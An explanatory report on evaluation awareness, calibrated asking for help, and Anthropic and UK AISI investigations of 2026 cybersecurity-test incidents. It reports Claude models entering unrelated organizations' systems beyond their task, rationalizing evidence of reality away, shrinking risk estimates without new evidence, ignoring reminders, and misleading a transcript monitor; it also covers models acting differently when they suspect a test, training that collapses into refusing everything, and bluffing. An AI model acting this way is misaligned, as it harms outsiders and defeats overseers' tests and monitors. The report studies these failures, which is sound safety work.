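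Larger models may rely less on a prompt's format to tell whether it is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to explain why a prompt was or wasn't a test, and had another model sort the explanations into categories. The table shows four of the six models. Their remaining explanations fell into other categories or none.

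| Model | Format or artificial-looking details | Reasoning about the purpose | Recognizing a known benchmark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 96.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 94.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 69.5% | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 66.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |

These results are compatible with Devbunova's. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a close relative of the one Devbunova studied, still relied mostly on surface cues, as did the larger Gemma. Nearly half of the larger Gemma's other explanations came from recognizing a known benchmark, which suggests familiarity rather than an understanding of the context. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may differ from what determined its answer. Twelve billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the leading models.

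The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether stronger models could tell a test from real use when the tasks were similar. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) took real coding sessions by the institute's staff, ran the same kinds of tasks in a simulated environment, and asked Claude models which of two transcripts came from a test. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

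The models did much better when the simulated tasks involved safety research that an AI system might have reason to sabotage. Their explanations often described these situations as unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues call this task-driven awareness, as opposed to awareness caused by an unrealistic environment. It may be partly unavoidable, because some of the situations that most need testing rarely occur in real use.

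### When a shortcut is enough

Suppose 95% of a benchmark's tests and 5% of its real requests are multiple-choice. A program that labels every multiple-choice question a test, and everything else real, would have an AUROC of 0.95. If the builder added enough casual tests and multiple-choice real requests to make the format equally common in both groups, the same program would score 0.5. So a correct label on the original benchmark can't show whether a model noticed anything beyond the format.

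Training on such labels would reward the shortcut too.

Format is still a sensible clue if nearly all multiple-choice questions come from tests. It becomes a problem when that pattern changes, for example when a real nurse pastes a multiple-choice form into a request. The assistant might then treat Hale's actual treatment as an exercise.

Balancing the format removes only that shortcut. As the experiment with different writers shows, a transcript can also contain traces of the model that produced it. A high score becomes more informative as the builder rules out more of these cues, but the builder can only rule out cues they have thought of.

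### The cost of recognizing tests

Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave in real use. If the model can tell the two apart and acts differently in each, the prediction can fail.

A simplified calculation shows how training this skill could make matters worse. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share r of the situations it takes to be real, and never misbehaves when it believes it is in a test. Let t be the share of tests it recognizes and f the share of real situations it mistakes for tests. Then:

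Misbehavior in tests = r(1 − t)

Misbehavior in real use = r(1 − f)

Suppose r is 10%. If the model treats half of tests and half of real situations as tests (t and f are both 50%), it misbehaves 5% of the time in both settings, so the test still measures its real-use behavior accurately. If training then raises t to 90% and lowers f to 10%, misbehavior falls to 1% in tests but rises to 9% in real use.

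Souly and colleagues similarly argue that their own test results can still be representative if tests and real use involve the same mix of tasks, because the tasks should then make a model suspect it is being tested equally often in both.

Actual behavior is more complicated than the calculation. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests and varied how they described the situation. Average compliance fell from 18.0% for the original requests to 12.2% when the prompt called the situation real, and to 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in some models, by 30 percentage points in one of them.

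Models that were better at detecting tests tended to change their behavior less when the description changed, with a correlation of −0.79, so detecting tests doesn't necessarily lead a model to exploit them. But a correlation across existing models doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained one model to detect tests better.

It is also hard to know when a model suspects a test. In the institute's simulated research tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility unprompted in 26.5% of cases, or 36.3% when it reasoned before answering. A model may also suspect a test without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found that they could use the models' activations to distinguish test prompts from real ones better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts showed no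 sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal was a poor predictor of which responses would mention a test.

These uncertainties already affect safety assessments. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by the four models they examined, but acknowledge that evaluation awareness complicates the result. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

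Telling a test from real use can also be useful, since a model that mistakes real systems for a simulation can cause serious damage, as happened during cybersecurity tests in 2026. But a developer who wants the office assistant to notice unfamiliar settings could accidentally train it to detect tests. If all the office requests are real and all the hospital requests are invented, every request labeled "unfamiliar" is also invented. The assistant could earn the full reward by recognizing invented requests, then treat a real hospital ward as familiar. Including real and invented requests from both workplaces would remove that particular shortcut.

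## Can asking for help in unfamiliar situations be trained?

Developers can train models to ask for help more selectively, and a program can score the results on tasks with known answers. But whether a model should ask depends not only on whether the situation is unfamiliar, but also on how likely the model is to make a mistake, how much harm the mistake would do, and how much trouble asking would cause.

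### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant can either answer a request itself or refer it to the hospital's records officer. Let p be the probability that its own answer would be wrong, L the loss from a wrong answer and c the cost of asking. If the officer is always right, acting alone costs pL on average and asking costs c. The assistant should therefore ask when:

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

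With L = 100 and c = 2, the assistant should ask whenever p is above 0.02. If p is 0.01 for an ordinary request, the expected loss from acting is 1, so the assistant should answer. If the word "oncology" raises p to 0.05, the expected loss is 5, so it should ask. When the officer also makes mistakes, with probability h, asking is worthwhile only if (p − h)L > c. For the oncology request, an officer who is wrong 4% of the time would not be worth consulting.

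A novelty forecast can help estimate p, the probability that the assistant's answer is wrong. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 1% of office requests and 5% of hospital requests, and let q be its forecast probability that a request comes from the hospital. Then p = 0.05q + 0.01(1 − q). A forecast of 0.8 gives p = 0.042, so the assistant should ask, and a forecast of 0.2 gives p = 0.018, so it should answer. Developers can train the forecast on the novelty label, but they have to measure the two error rates on requests with known answers.

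The loss L also has to come from outside. Sending a nurse to the wrong meeting room wastes five minutes, while telling an estranged relative where to find Hale could be dangerous. The table shows the total cost of three policies over 1,000 requests, of which 900 look familiar (p = 0.01) and 100 look unfamiliar (p = 0.05). Each question costs 2, and the officer is always right.

| Policy | L = 10 | L = 100 | L = 1,000 |
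|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never ask | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Ask when the request looks unfamiliar | 290 | 1,100 | 9,200 |
| Always ask | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Every column uses the same requests and novelty detector, but each of the three policies is best for one value of L.

The drawbacks of asking vary too. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several agents that share one person's attention, where the right choice for one agent depends on whether the person is free and what the other agents need. An agent may also do better to ask early if it can do other work while it waits.

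### Handing control to an expert

In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (2025), Danesh, Trinh and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn when to ask for help without interacting with the expert during training. In their benchmark, YRC-Bench (short for "yield and request control"), an agent called the novice masters a set of training tasks alone. It then faces changed tasks, such as larger mazes or harder game levels, alongside an expert that can do them. At every step, a coordination rule decides which of the two acts.

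The 19 environments are three navigation tasks, 11 video games and five tasks for a robot arm. Each step under the expert's control lowers the score by α times the expert's average reward per step. Danesh and colleagues vary α between 0 and 1 and combine the results. At α = 1, a rule that always asks the expert for help scores about zero, so it can't do well overall.

Most rules for when to ask for help need a threshold, which is hard to set without access to the expert or the changed tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore simulate the situation on the training tasks, using a weakened novice as the novice and the fully trained novice as the expert. This requires knowing roughly how badly the real novice will do on the changed tasks, and they left out environments where they could not build a good enough simulation.

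None of the 23 methods compared was the best in more than three of the 19 environments. The OOD detector, Deep SVDD, learns a small sphere around its representations of familiar states and calls the expert when a state falls outside it. Simple rules based on the novice's confidence in its next action significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments. A rule that called the expert at random, with a probability tuned in the rehearsal, also beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Such a rule can call for the right amount of help, but its timing is random, so its success suggests that the other scores often added little.

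Danesh and colleagues improved performance substantially in 10 environments by training coordination rules with access to the expert and the changed tasks, which shows that better rules exist. They conclude that a threshold on a single score is often too simple. However, their comparison covers only one kind of OOD detector and uses simulated experts with a fixed penalty per step for any given α.

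### Caution without a list of dangers

In earlier work, *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tried to produce caution without telling the agent which situations are dangerous or which actions are safe. They trained an agent on images of handwritten digits, with 11 possible actions. Ten actions each name a digit and earn a reward of 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25, so it works like a request for help, but the agent sees only a numbered action. The researchers then showed the agent images of clothing and letters, for which it had never received any reward.

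An agent that relied on a single neural network to predict rewards chose the eleventh action for less than 2% of the clothing images. The network usually predicted a higher reward for naming some digit. The cautious method instead trains 2,000 networks on the same digits. They all predict a reward of about 0.25 for the eleventh action, because it has always given that reward, but their predictions for naming a digit differ when the image shows a boot. The method repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the agent's choices according to the k networks that predict the lowest rewards.

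With k = 1, N = 20 and separate planning for each image, the agent asked for help on 89% of clothing images and 68% of letters, but only about 2% of new digits. The letters it treated as digits, such as "o" and "s", tended to look like digits. When the method planned for all the clothing images together or all the letters together, the agent asked for help on 29% of the clothing images and 6% of the letters.

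The same method produced caution in a simple driving game. During training, obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the more cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed.

The agent still has to learn from experience that some action is reliable. When the networks were trained on only 1% of the digit images, with some noise in the rewards, they didn't learn that the eleventh action reliably gave a reward of 0.25, and the pessimistic method no longer produced caution. In the hospital, the assistant could learn to consult the records officer this way only if referring requests to someone had worked consistently in the office. The method also assumes that the agent knows how its actions change the world and is uncertain only about their rewards. Mohammedalamen and colleagues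 acknowledge that most practical uses would require relaxing this assumption.

### Noticing a problem and answering anyway

Language models can already ask questions or say that they don't know, but they often fail to do so when they should. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One example gives a dose per kilogram and asks how much medicine to give a dog, but leaves out the dog's weight. Other questions have false premises or no known answer. A model can abstain by declining to answer, expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing.

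Making models larger had almost no effect on how often they abstained correctly. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where that training improves accuracy. Some models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and the language model that graded abstention agreed with human annotators only 88% of the time. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it.

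A later benchmark tests whether models ask the right questions while they work. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For instance, a query might require counting "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". The model can ask a simulated colleague, who gives the missing information only if the question is about one of the gaps. The table shows results for the database tasks, where a pass means succeeding in at least one of three attempts.

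| Model | Passes with full information | Passes when it must ask | Gaps resolved | Relevant questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

None of the four models passed more than 9.4% of the programming tasks when it had to ask. Newer models have since replaced them, but the results show that a model can be capable of a task and still not recognize that it needs to ask about it.

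An external novelty detector might help a model decide when to ask for help. In *Surprise as a Signal for Plasticity and Metacognition*, Mouchon (2026) connected one to a model that handles images and text. Depending on the detector's score, the model answers confidently, hedges or asks the user to explain. In a small test, repeated with different concepts, the detector distinguished 15 concepts the system had been taught from 15 it had not with an AUROC of 0.966, compared with 0.618 for the model's own stated confidence. However, the score thresholds are fixed, so the system asks about a dangerous object no more readily than a harmless one.

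### Rewarding honest confidence

Standard training with checkable answers gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 5% chance of being correct earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so training favors guessing. Warning models about penalties for errors may not undo this. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that leading models still failed to abstain effectively when told that they could abstain and that errors would be severely penalized.

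Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced the method that Puri and colleagues later extended to several answers at once. Called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), it subtracts a Brier penalty for the model's stated confidence q from the usual reward:

R = a − (q − a)²

Here a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If the answer has probability s of being correct, the expected reward is s² − (q − s)². As with the novelty forecast, honest reporting (q = s) maximizes the expected reward. That maximum is s², so more reliable answers earn more, and the model has no incentive to give a bad answer just because it can be certain that the answer is wrong.

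Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with some of the supporting paragraphs removed. Ordinary training produced 63.0% accuracy and an average gap of 37 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) produced 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points. On six other question sets, the gap was 21 points with RLCR, 46 with ordinary training and 40 before either kind of training.

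The training thus carried over to new kinds of questions, but an average gap of 21 points is too large for the hospital example, where the choice depends on reliably telling a 1% error rate from a 5% one. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) likewise finds that the benefit of asking depends on how well calibrated an agent's estimate of its own success is.

If the confidence is trained separately from the decision, a developer can set the threshold c/L later without retraining the model, and can choose a lower one for questions about patients than for questions about meeting rooms.

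### Why rewarding caution alone produces a model that always asks

If a developer rewards the assistant only for avoiding mistakes, a question or a correct answer earns 1 and an error earns 0. Answering earns 1 − p on average, where p is the chance of error, so the assistant earns the most by asking whenever p is above zero, even about the meeting rooms it has handled correctly for years.

Training only on cases that call for caution can have the same effect. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether programs contain bugs. A model earned a reward for answering "buggy" if it supplied an input that made the program fail, and a smaller reward for answering "correct", whether or not the program was correct. When one model trained only on buggy programs, the share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% to 0% within 30 training steps.

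Including both buggy and correct programs doesn't solve the problem unless the payoffs are also balanced. On a buggy program, bluffing with an unchecked verdict always earns b. Looking for the bug earns sr on average, where s is the chance of finding it and r is the reward for doing so. If r = 1 and s = 0.7, training favors looking for bugs when b is 0.5 and bluffing when b is 0.8. In experiments on logic problems, code and school mathematics, no run with sr above b ended in bluffing. But when sr was three times b, the two code models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time, down from 80% and 74%. The models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

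The same comparison applies when the guaranteed reward is for caution. A common scheme gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. If the answer has probability s of being correct, the expected reward for answering is s − λ(1 − s), so the model should answer only when s > λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule, another form of the ask-or-act rule. With L = 100 and c = 2, the equivalent λ is 49, and the model should answer only if it is at least 98% sure.

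Even with this balanced reward, training can produce a model that refuses everything, as *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose λ is 4.5, and the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 20% of the time on the other half. Answering earns an average of 0.45 on the first half and −3.4 on the second, or about −1.48 overall. The best policy is to answer only the first half. But if training adjusts a single tendency to answer that applies to all questions, the large losses on the second half push the model toward refusing everything. This raises the average reward from −1.48 to 0, so training appears to be working.

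The model can then get stuck. If it answers with probability g, the training signal for changing g is proportional to g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when g is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when g is 0.001. The same factor weakens the penalty that developers use to keep a model close to its original behavior.

Che and colleagues observed this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On 500 questions it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the difficult questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A larger model also collapsed, but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps.

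One recommended approach is to have the model always answer and report its confidence during training, and to apply the confidence threshold for asking for help only when the model is in use. The reward must also include correctness. With only the Brier penalty, a model with a 40% chance of being right could do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting zero confidence.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, keep the choice to abstain in training but change the objective. In a maze where the agent could reach a difficult goal or retreat to an easy safe square, two standard training methods taught it always to retreat when the safe square paid 0.4. With one of them, a payment of 0.1 taught it almost never to retreat. Their alternative is to maximize:

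(1 − f) log P(success) + f log(1 − P(error))

Here f, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly training favors caution. The first logarithm falls without limit as success becomes rare, so training still pushes the agent to solve the task after it starts to retreat.

On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on at least 73% of the problems, most of which it would otherwise have got wrong. It learned to do this without labels showing when to abstain.

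### Which parts a program can check

When a task has a known outcome, a program can check whether the model needed help by having it try the task alone and comparing its result with that outcome. This check can give a different result after further training, because the model may learn to handle a request it now gets wrong, whereas a novelty label stays the same as long as the request's source does.

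If a task's builder knows what information is missing, a program can also check whether the model asked for it. Trinh and colleagues' main score, Ask-F1, combines the share of gaps resolved with the share of questions that are relevant. A model that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward based on this score improved its questions and its pass rate, and the gains carried over between database and programming tasks. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) also rewards a model for identifying the missing information after it declines to answer.

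A single question is harder to judge by its outcome. At p = 0.05, L = 100 and c = 2, the assistant should ask, even though its answer would have been right 19 times out of 20. A program that penalized every unnecessary question could train the assistant to stop asking. A better test adds up the losses from all the errors and questions over many requests, as in the earlier table. The program can count the errors and questions, but someone has to supply L and c.

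A program can verify that a room was free at three, but it can't check an answer to a request about Hale's appointments until someone decides who may see them. If the hospital has kept the records officer's past rulings, a program can measure how closely the assistant's answers agree with them.

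## What happened when models in a test reached the real internet?

In several cybersecurity tests in 2026, Claude models either mistook real systems for parts of a simulation or recognized them as real and kept going. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) compares how the models judged the evidence about their surroundings with what they did next. The difference matters for any plan to train models on novelty labels, because the models would be graded only on their judgment and not on their actions.

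### Anthropic's two explanations

The models were all doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice machine and retrieving a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions didn't specify which systems were in scope. In each incident, a Claude model gained unauthorized access to the systems of an unrelated organization, and in some cases it read or changed data there.

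There were four incidents across seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic studied three in depth. Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model caused one each, and Claude Opus 4.7 caused the third in four runs. The fourth, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, has had only a preliminary review. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. The evidence comes from very few runs, by models with different training.

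*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), Anthropic's first account of the incidents, called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a model during a test). The account argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that the systems they found were simulated.

By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing a task despite possible harm. It still thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents.

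The September assessment uses four methods:

- reading the reasoning that the models wrote between actions
- interrupting a transcript with a question and collecting many answers
- replaying a transcript from a chosen point, often after editing it, to see whether the model acts differently
- examining the models' internal activations

Each method has weaknesses. Written reasoning may be incomplete, answers depend on how a question is worded, and a model may behave unusually in an edited transcript. Anthropic also used other language models to classify most of the results and could not check all of their decisions, so it is more confident in the differences between conditions than in the absolute percentages.

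Anthropic has agreed to give METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, wide access for its own investigation of all four incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. Two related METR publications cover other matters. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident with OpenAI's agents. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's own report from August.

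### The same evidence in and out of context

Mythos 5 could usually recognize signs of a real system when it saw them separately. Anthropic showed each output from the model's software tools during the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the task, the model clearly said so for only about 1% of its actions. For 72%, it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and for the other 27% it didn't address the question.

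Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked the copies about every output, while nobody asked the original model. That could explain the original model's silence in 27% of cases, but not its wrong descriptions in 72%.

Anthropic had also told the original model, but not the copies, that there was no internet access. That was a good reason to doubt a single sign of a real system, but it became weaker as the signs accumulated. Suppose a model starts with a 1-in-1,000 probability that its environment is real. A clue that is 20 times as likely in a real environment as in a simulated one raises the probability to about 2%. A second such clue raises it to 29% and a third to 89%, if the clues are independent. If any good simulation would reproduce all three, the second and third add less.

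Mythos 5 tended to treat each realistic detail as a sign of an elaborate simulation, rather than letting the evidence accumulate in this way. For example, when outsiders' automated systems reacted to its actions, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. It had considered early on that it might be on the real internet, but dismissed the idea in its next step and never tested it systematically.

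Training may have contributed to this. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulated, so its models may lean toward assuming an environment is simulated whenever they are uncertain. Like a novelty forecast, an estimate of whether an environment is simulated can fit the mix of environments in training but be badly wrong in real use.

The model's answers also changed as the task went on. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its harmful plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. This share later dropped to about 15% and was close to zero when the model carried out the plan. It rose to between 30% and 40% after the harness replaced the earlier transcript with a summary for the second time. Evidence that the environment was real had been growing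 throughout, so something else in the context must have influenced the answers.

Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to an ordinary question, but in 27% when the researchers described the answer as a private note that the test's operators wouldn't read. This suggests that some of its answers understated its doubts.

The model's internal activations weakly support the same idea. Anthropic used a tool that translates activations into short written explanations. In 44 of the 234 actions for which the model described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, the tool's explanation indicated that the environment was real. But the tool sometimes invents details, so Anthropic doesn't consider this result decisive.

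A model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the model. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of the model's actions in this incident. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Because of the reasoning, the monitor had treated the environment as simulated and the activity as harmless.

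### When better recognition changes nothing

To test whether a model behaves better once it recognizes where it is, Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from two early points and added technical details that suggested either a real system or a simulated one.

When signs of a real system were added just before the model committed to its plan, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Its behavior didn't change significantly, and it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of replays whether the added details suggested a real system, suggested a simulation or were absent. A program that graded only what the model said about its surroundings would therefore have recorded a large improvement and missed the lack of change in its actions.

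Many of those statements were hedged. In one replay, the model wrote that it seemed to have found either the real service or a very complete simulation, and that it would proceed regardless. When the researchers asked directly whether its actions might affect real people or systems, the model acknowledged this in 17% of its answers with the added signs of reality and 10% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

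An unambiguous statement had a much larger effect. The researchers added one line to a tool's output to tell the model that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, not an imitation. The model then never continued with its original plan, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So it did avoid a target when it couldn't call it simulated. But real systems rarely come with a label like this, and a hospital's calendar wouldn't include a note that office rules no longer apply.

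Mythos 5 also sometimes lowered its estimate of the danger instead of changing its plan. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to no more than 1% or 2%, though it had received no new evidence. In the earlier example of when to ask for help, a 5% risk was high enough to call for a question, but a 1% risk wasn't. Across all the cases in which the model admitted some possibility of harm and was then asked why it was proceeding, it switched to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its actions only 7% of the time.

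### How quickly a reminder wears off

The added clues changed what Mythos 5 could infer about its surroundings. In another experiment, Anthropic told it directly, in a user message, that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that it must not interact with any others. The table shows how often the model then stopped, by the number of its own turns between that message and the moment of decision.

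| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---:|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The model could understand the instruction, since it usually followed it when the reminder was the last thing in its context. Anthropic suggests that after a few turns of its own activity, the model had enough momentum to override the instruction. Anthropic found the same pattern in the incidents with the research model and Opus 4.7, and suspects that momentum also biased how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence.

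The way the researchers edited the transcript may have exaggerated the decline. The turns after the reminder came from the original run, which had no reminder. This makes it look as if the model has already ignored the instruction one to three times, which might make it more likely to do so again. Letting the model choose every action after the reminder would avoid this problem.

Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about tests that ask for a judgment right after presenting the relevant information. An assistant might correctly refuse to disclose Hale's appointments just after reading the hospital's policy, then disclose them an hour later, after many routine requests.

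### A model that stopped once

The research model examined more carefully whether its surroundings were real. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model looked for it elsewhere and reached the internet. It then used roughly 50,000 tokens to investigate whether that internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica.

Some of the evidence was ambiguous. For example, the security certificates the model checked were genuine, but some responses seemed to arrive too fast to have come from distant machines. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence separately to a fresh copy of the model, the copy interpreted 66% of the pieces as signs of the real internet. The original model had interpreted only 31% that way, 38% as signs of a simulation, and 24% as ambiguous. It gave no interpretation of the rest.

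This gap is smaller than Mythos 5's, but the two aren't directly comparable. The research model's figures cover only the period when it was actively considering the question, whereas Mythos 5 hardly considered it at all. The research model reached the same wrong conclusion in 75% of replays of that period, so the original error was not due to chance.

Unlike Mythos 5, the research model readily admitted its bias. When the researchers pointed out that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, it conceded at least part of the criticism in every answer. In 28% of its answers, it also revised its conclusion and called the environment real.

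Late in the run, the model recognized the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped its attack. In July, Anthropic had treated this as an encouraging sign that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But when Anthropic replayed the transcript from that point for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

The original outcome is more reassuring if these decisions are independent. If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions (1 − 0.945¹⁰) and about an 82% chance within 300. If the decisions are strongly correlated, a model that continues once may continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

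Recognition affected this model's behavior. The model never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the situation was real. Inserting a neutral sentence instead led it to stop in 14% of replays, so the interruption itself may have had a small effect.

In replays of the earlier investigation, Anthropic showed the model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. The model never attacked the real targets, but it always began looking for a simulated target it might be allowed to attack. That search could eventually lead it to mistake another real system for part of the exercise.

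### A way to give up

The research model's task had become impossible, and the model had no way to end it. Anthropic therefore tested new instructions that let the model end the task with a command if it believed a failure in its environment prevented it from finishing. The model had to give a valid reason, and there would be no penalty for ending the task.

When given the option to abandon the task, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target had shut down. In replays from the later point when it was considering whether the internet was real, it abandoned the task within ten turns 40% of the time. Offering this option had a much larger effect than the evidence in the original transcript, which led the model to stop in 5.5% of replays, although that comparison uses a different point in the run.

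Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model was somewhat hesitant to attack systems that might be real. But the new instructions applied to broken environments, not real targets, so the model may instead have been willing to give up on an impossible task when it could do so without failing. Either way, the model's choice to stop depends partly on whether stopping counts as failure.

The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, recognized that the task was now impossible and tried to end it with a command, which failed because of another configuration error. It tried to end the task seven more times, but between attempts it found and entered an outside organization's system. It described that system as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps and never addressed whether it had permission.

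### Recognizing a real company without asking about permission

Opus 4.7 identified its surroundings better than the other two models that Anthropic studied in depth. Its fictional target had almost the same name as a real company, and when the model found that company's website, it described the site and its users as real. When Anthropic interrupted the transcript to ask whether the company was real and operating, 89% of the model's answers were yes and the rest were uncertain.

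But it also said in 75% of its answers that it was authorized to access the company's system. It reasoned that the organizers must have included the system because it was reachable from the exercise and shared the target's name. In the hospital, the equivalent mistake would be for the assistant to assume it may read out Hale's appointments because it can open the calendar.

Opus 4.7 almost never questioned this assumption on its own, raising ownership or permission in only 1.5% of replays of the key moments. But when the researchers asked more specifically who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model always conceded that the authorization did not cover it.

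Its own estimates should have prompted such a question. When the researchers asked it to divide its confidence among three possibilities, it gave an average of 47% to a real company with an arrangement with the organizers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated real company. A one-in-four chance of harming an outsider is easily enough reason to check.

Replays with added information support this diagnosis. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 still interacted with the real company's system. The last column covers more intrusive actions, such as changing data or trying to get around access controls.

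| Information added to the transcript | Only viewed pages or data | Took more intrusive actions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 already believed it. The notice about permission reduced the model's total rate of interaction from about 69% to 23%, and the operator's message ended the interaction. A better detector of real systems would not have helped, because a model can recognize a setting without knowing what it is allowed to do there.

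The three models therefore needed different corrections. Mythos 5 misread the evidence, and when more clues improved its statements, it still didn't act on them. The research model also misread the evidence but was more likely to stop when it recognized a real target. Opus 4.7 read the evidence correctly but didn't check what it was allowed to do.

### The UK institute's experiments

The UK AI Security Institute found a similar gap between statements and actions after a separate incident in its own tests, where the testers had deliberately enabled internet access, as was their standard practice. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations.

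The institute investigated the most serious of these runs, in which the model targeted a real person who maintains a piece of public software. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run without internet access. During long tasks, the harness periodically replaces the transcript with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise.

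After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued the attack in three of 25 replays.

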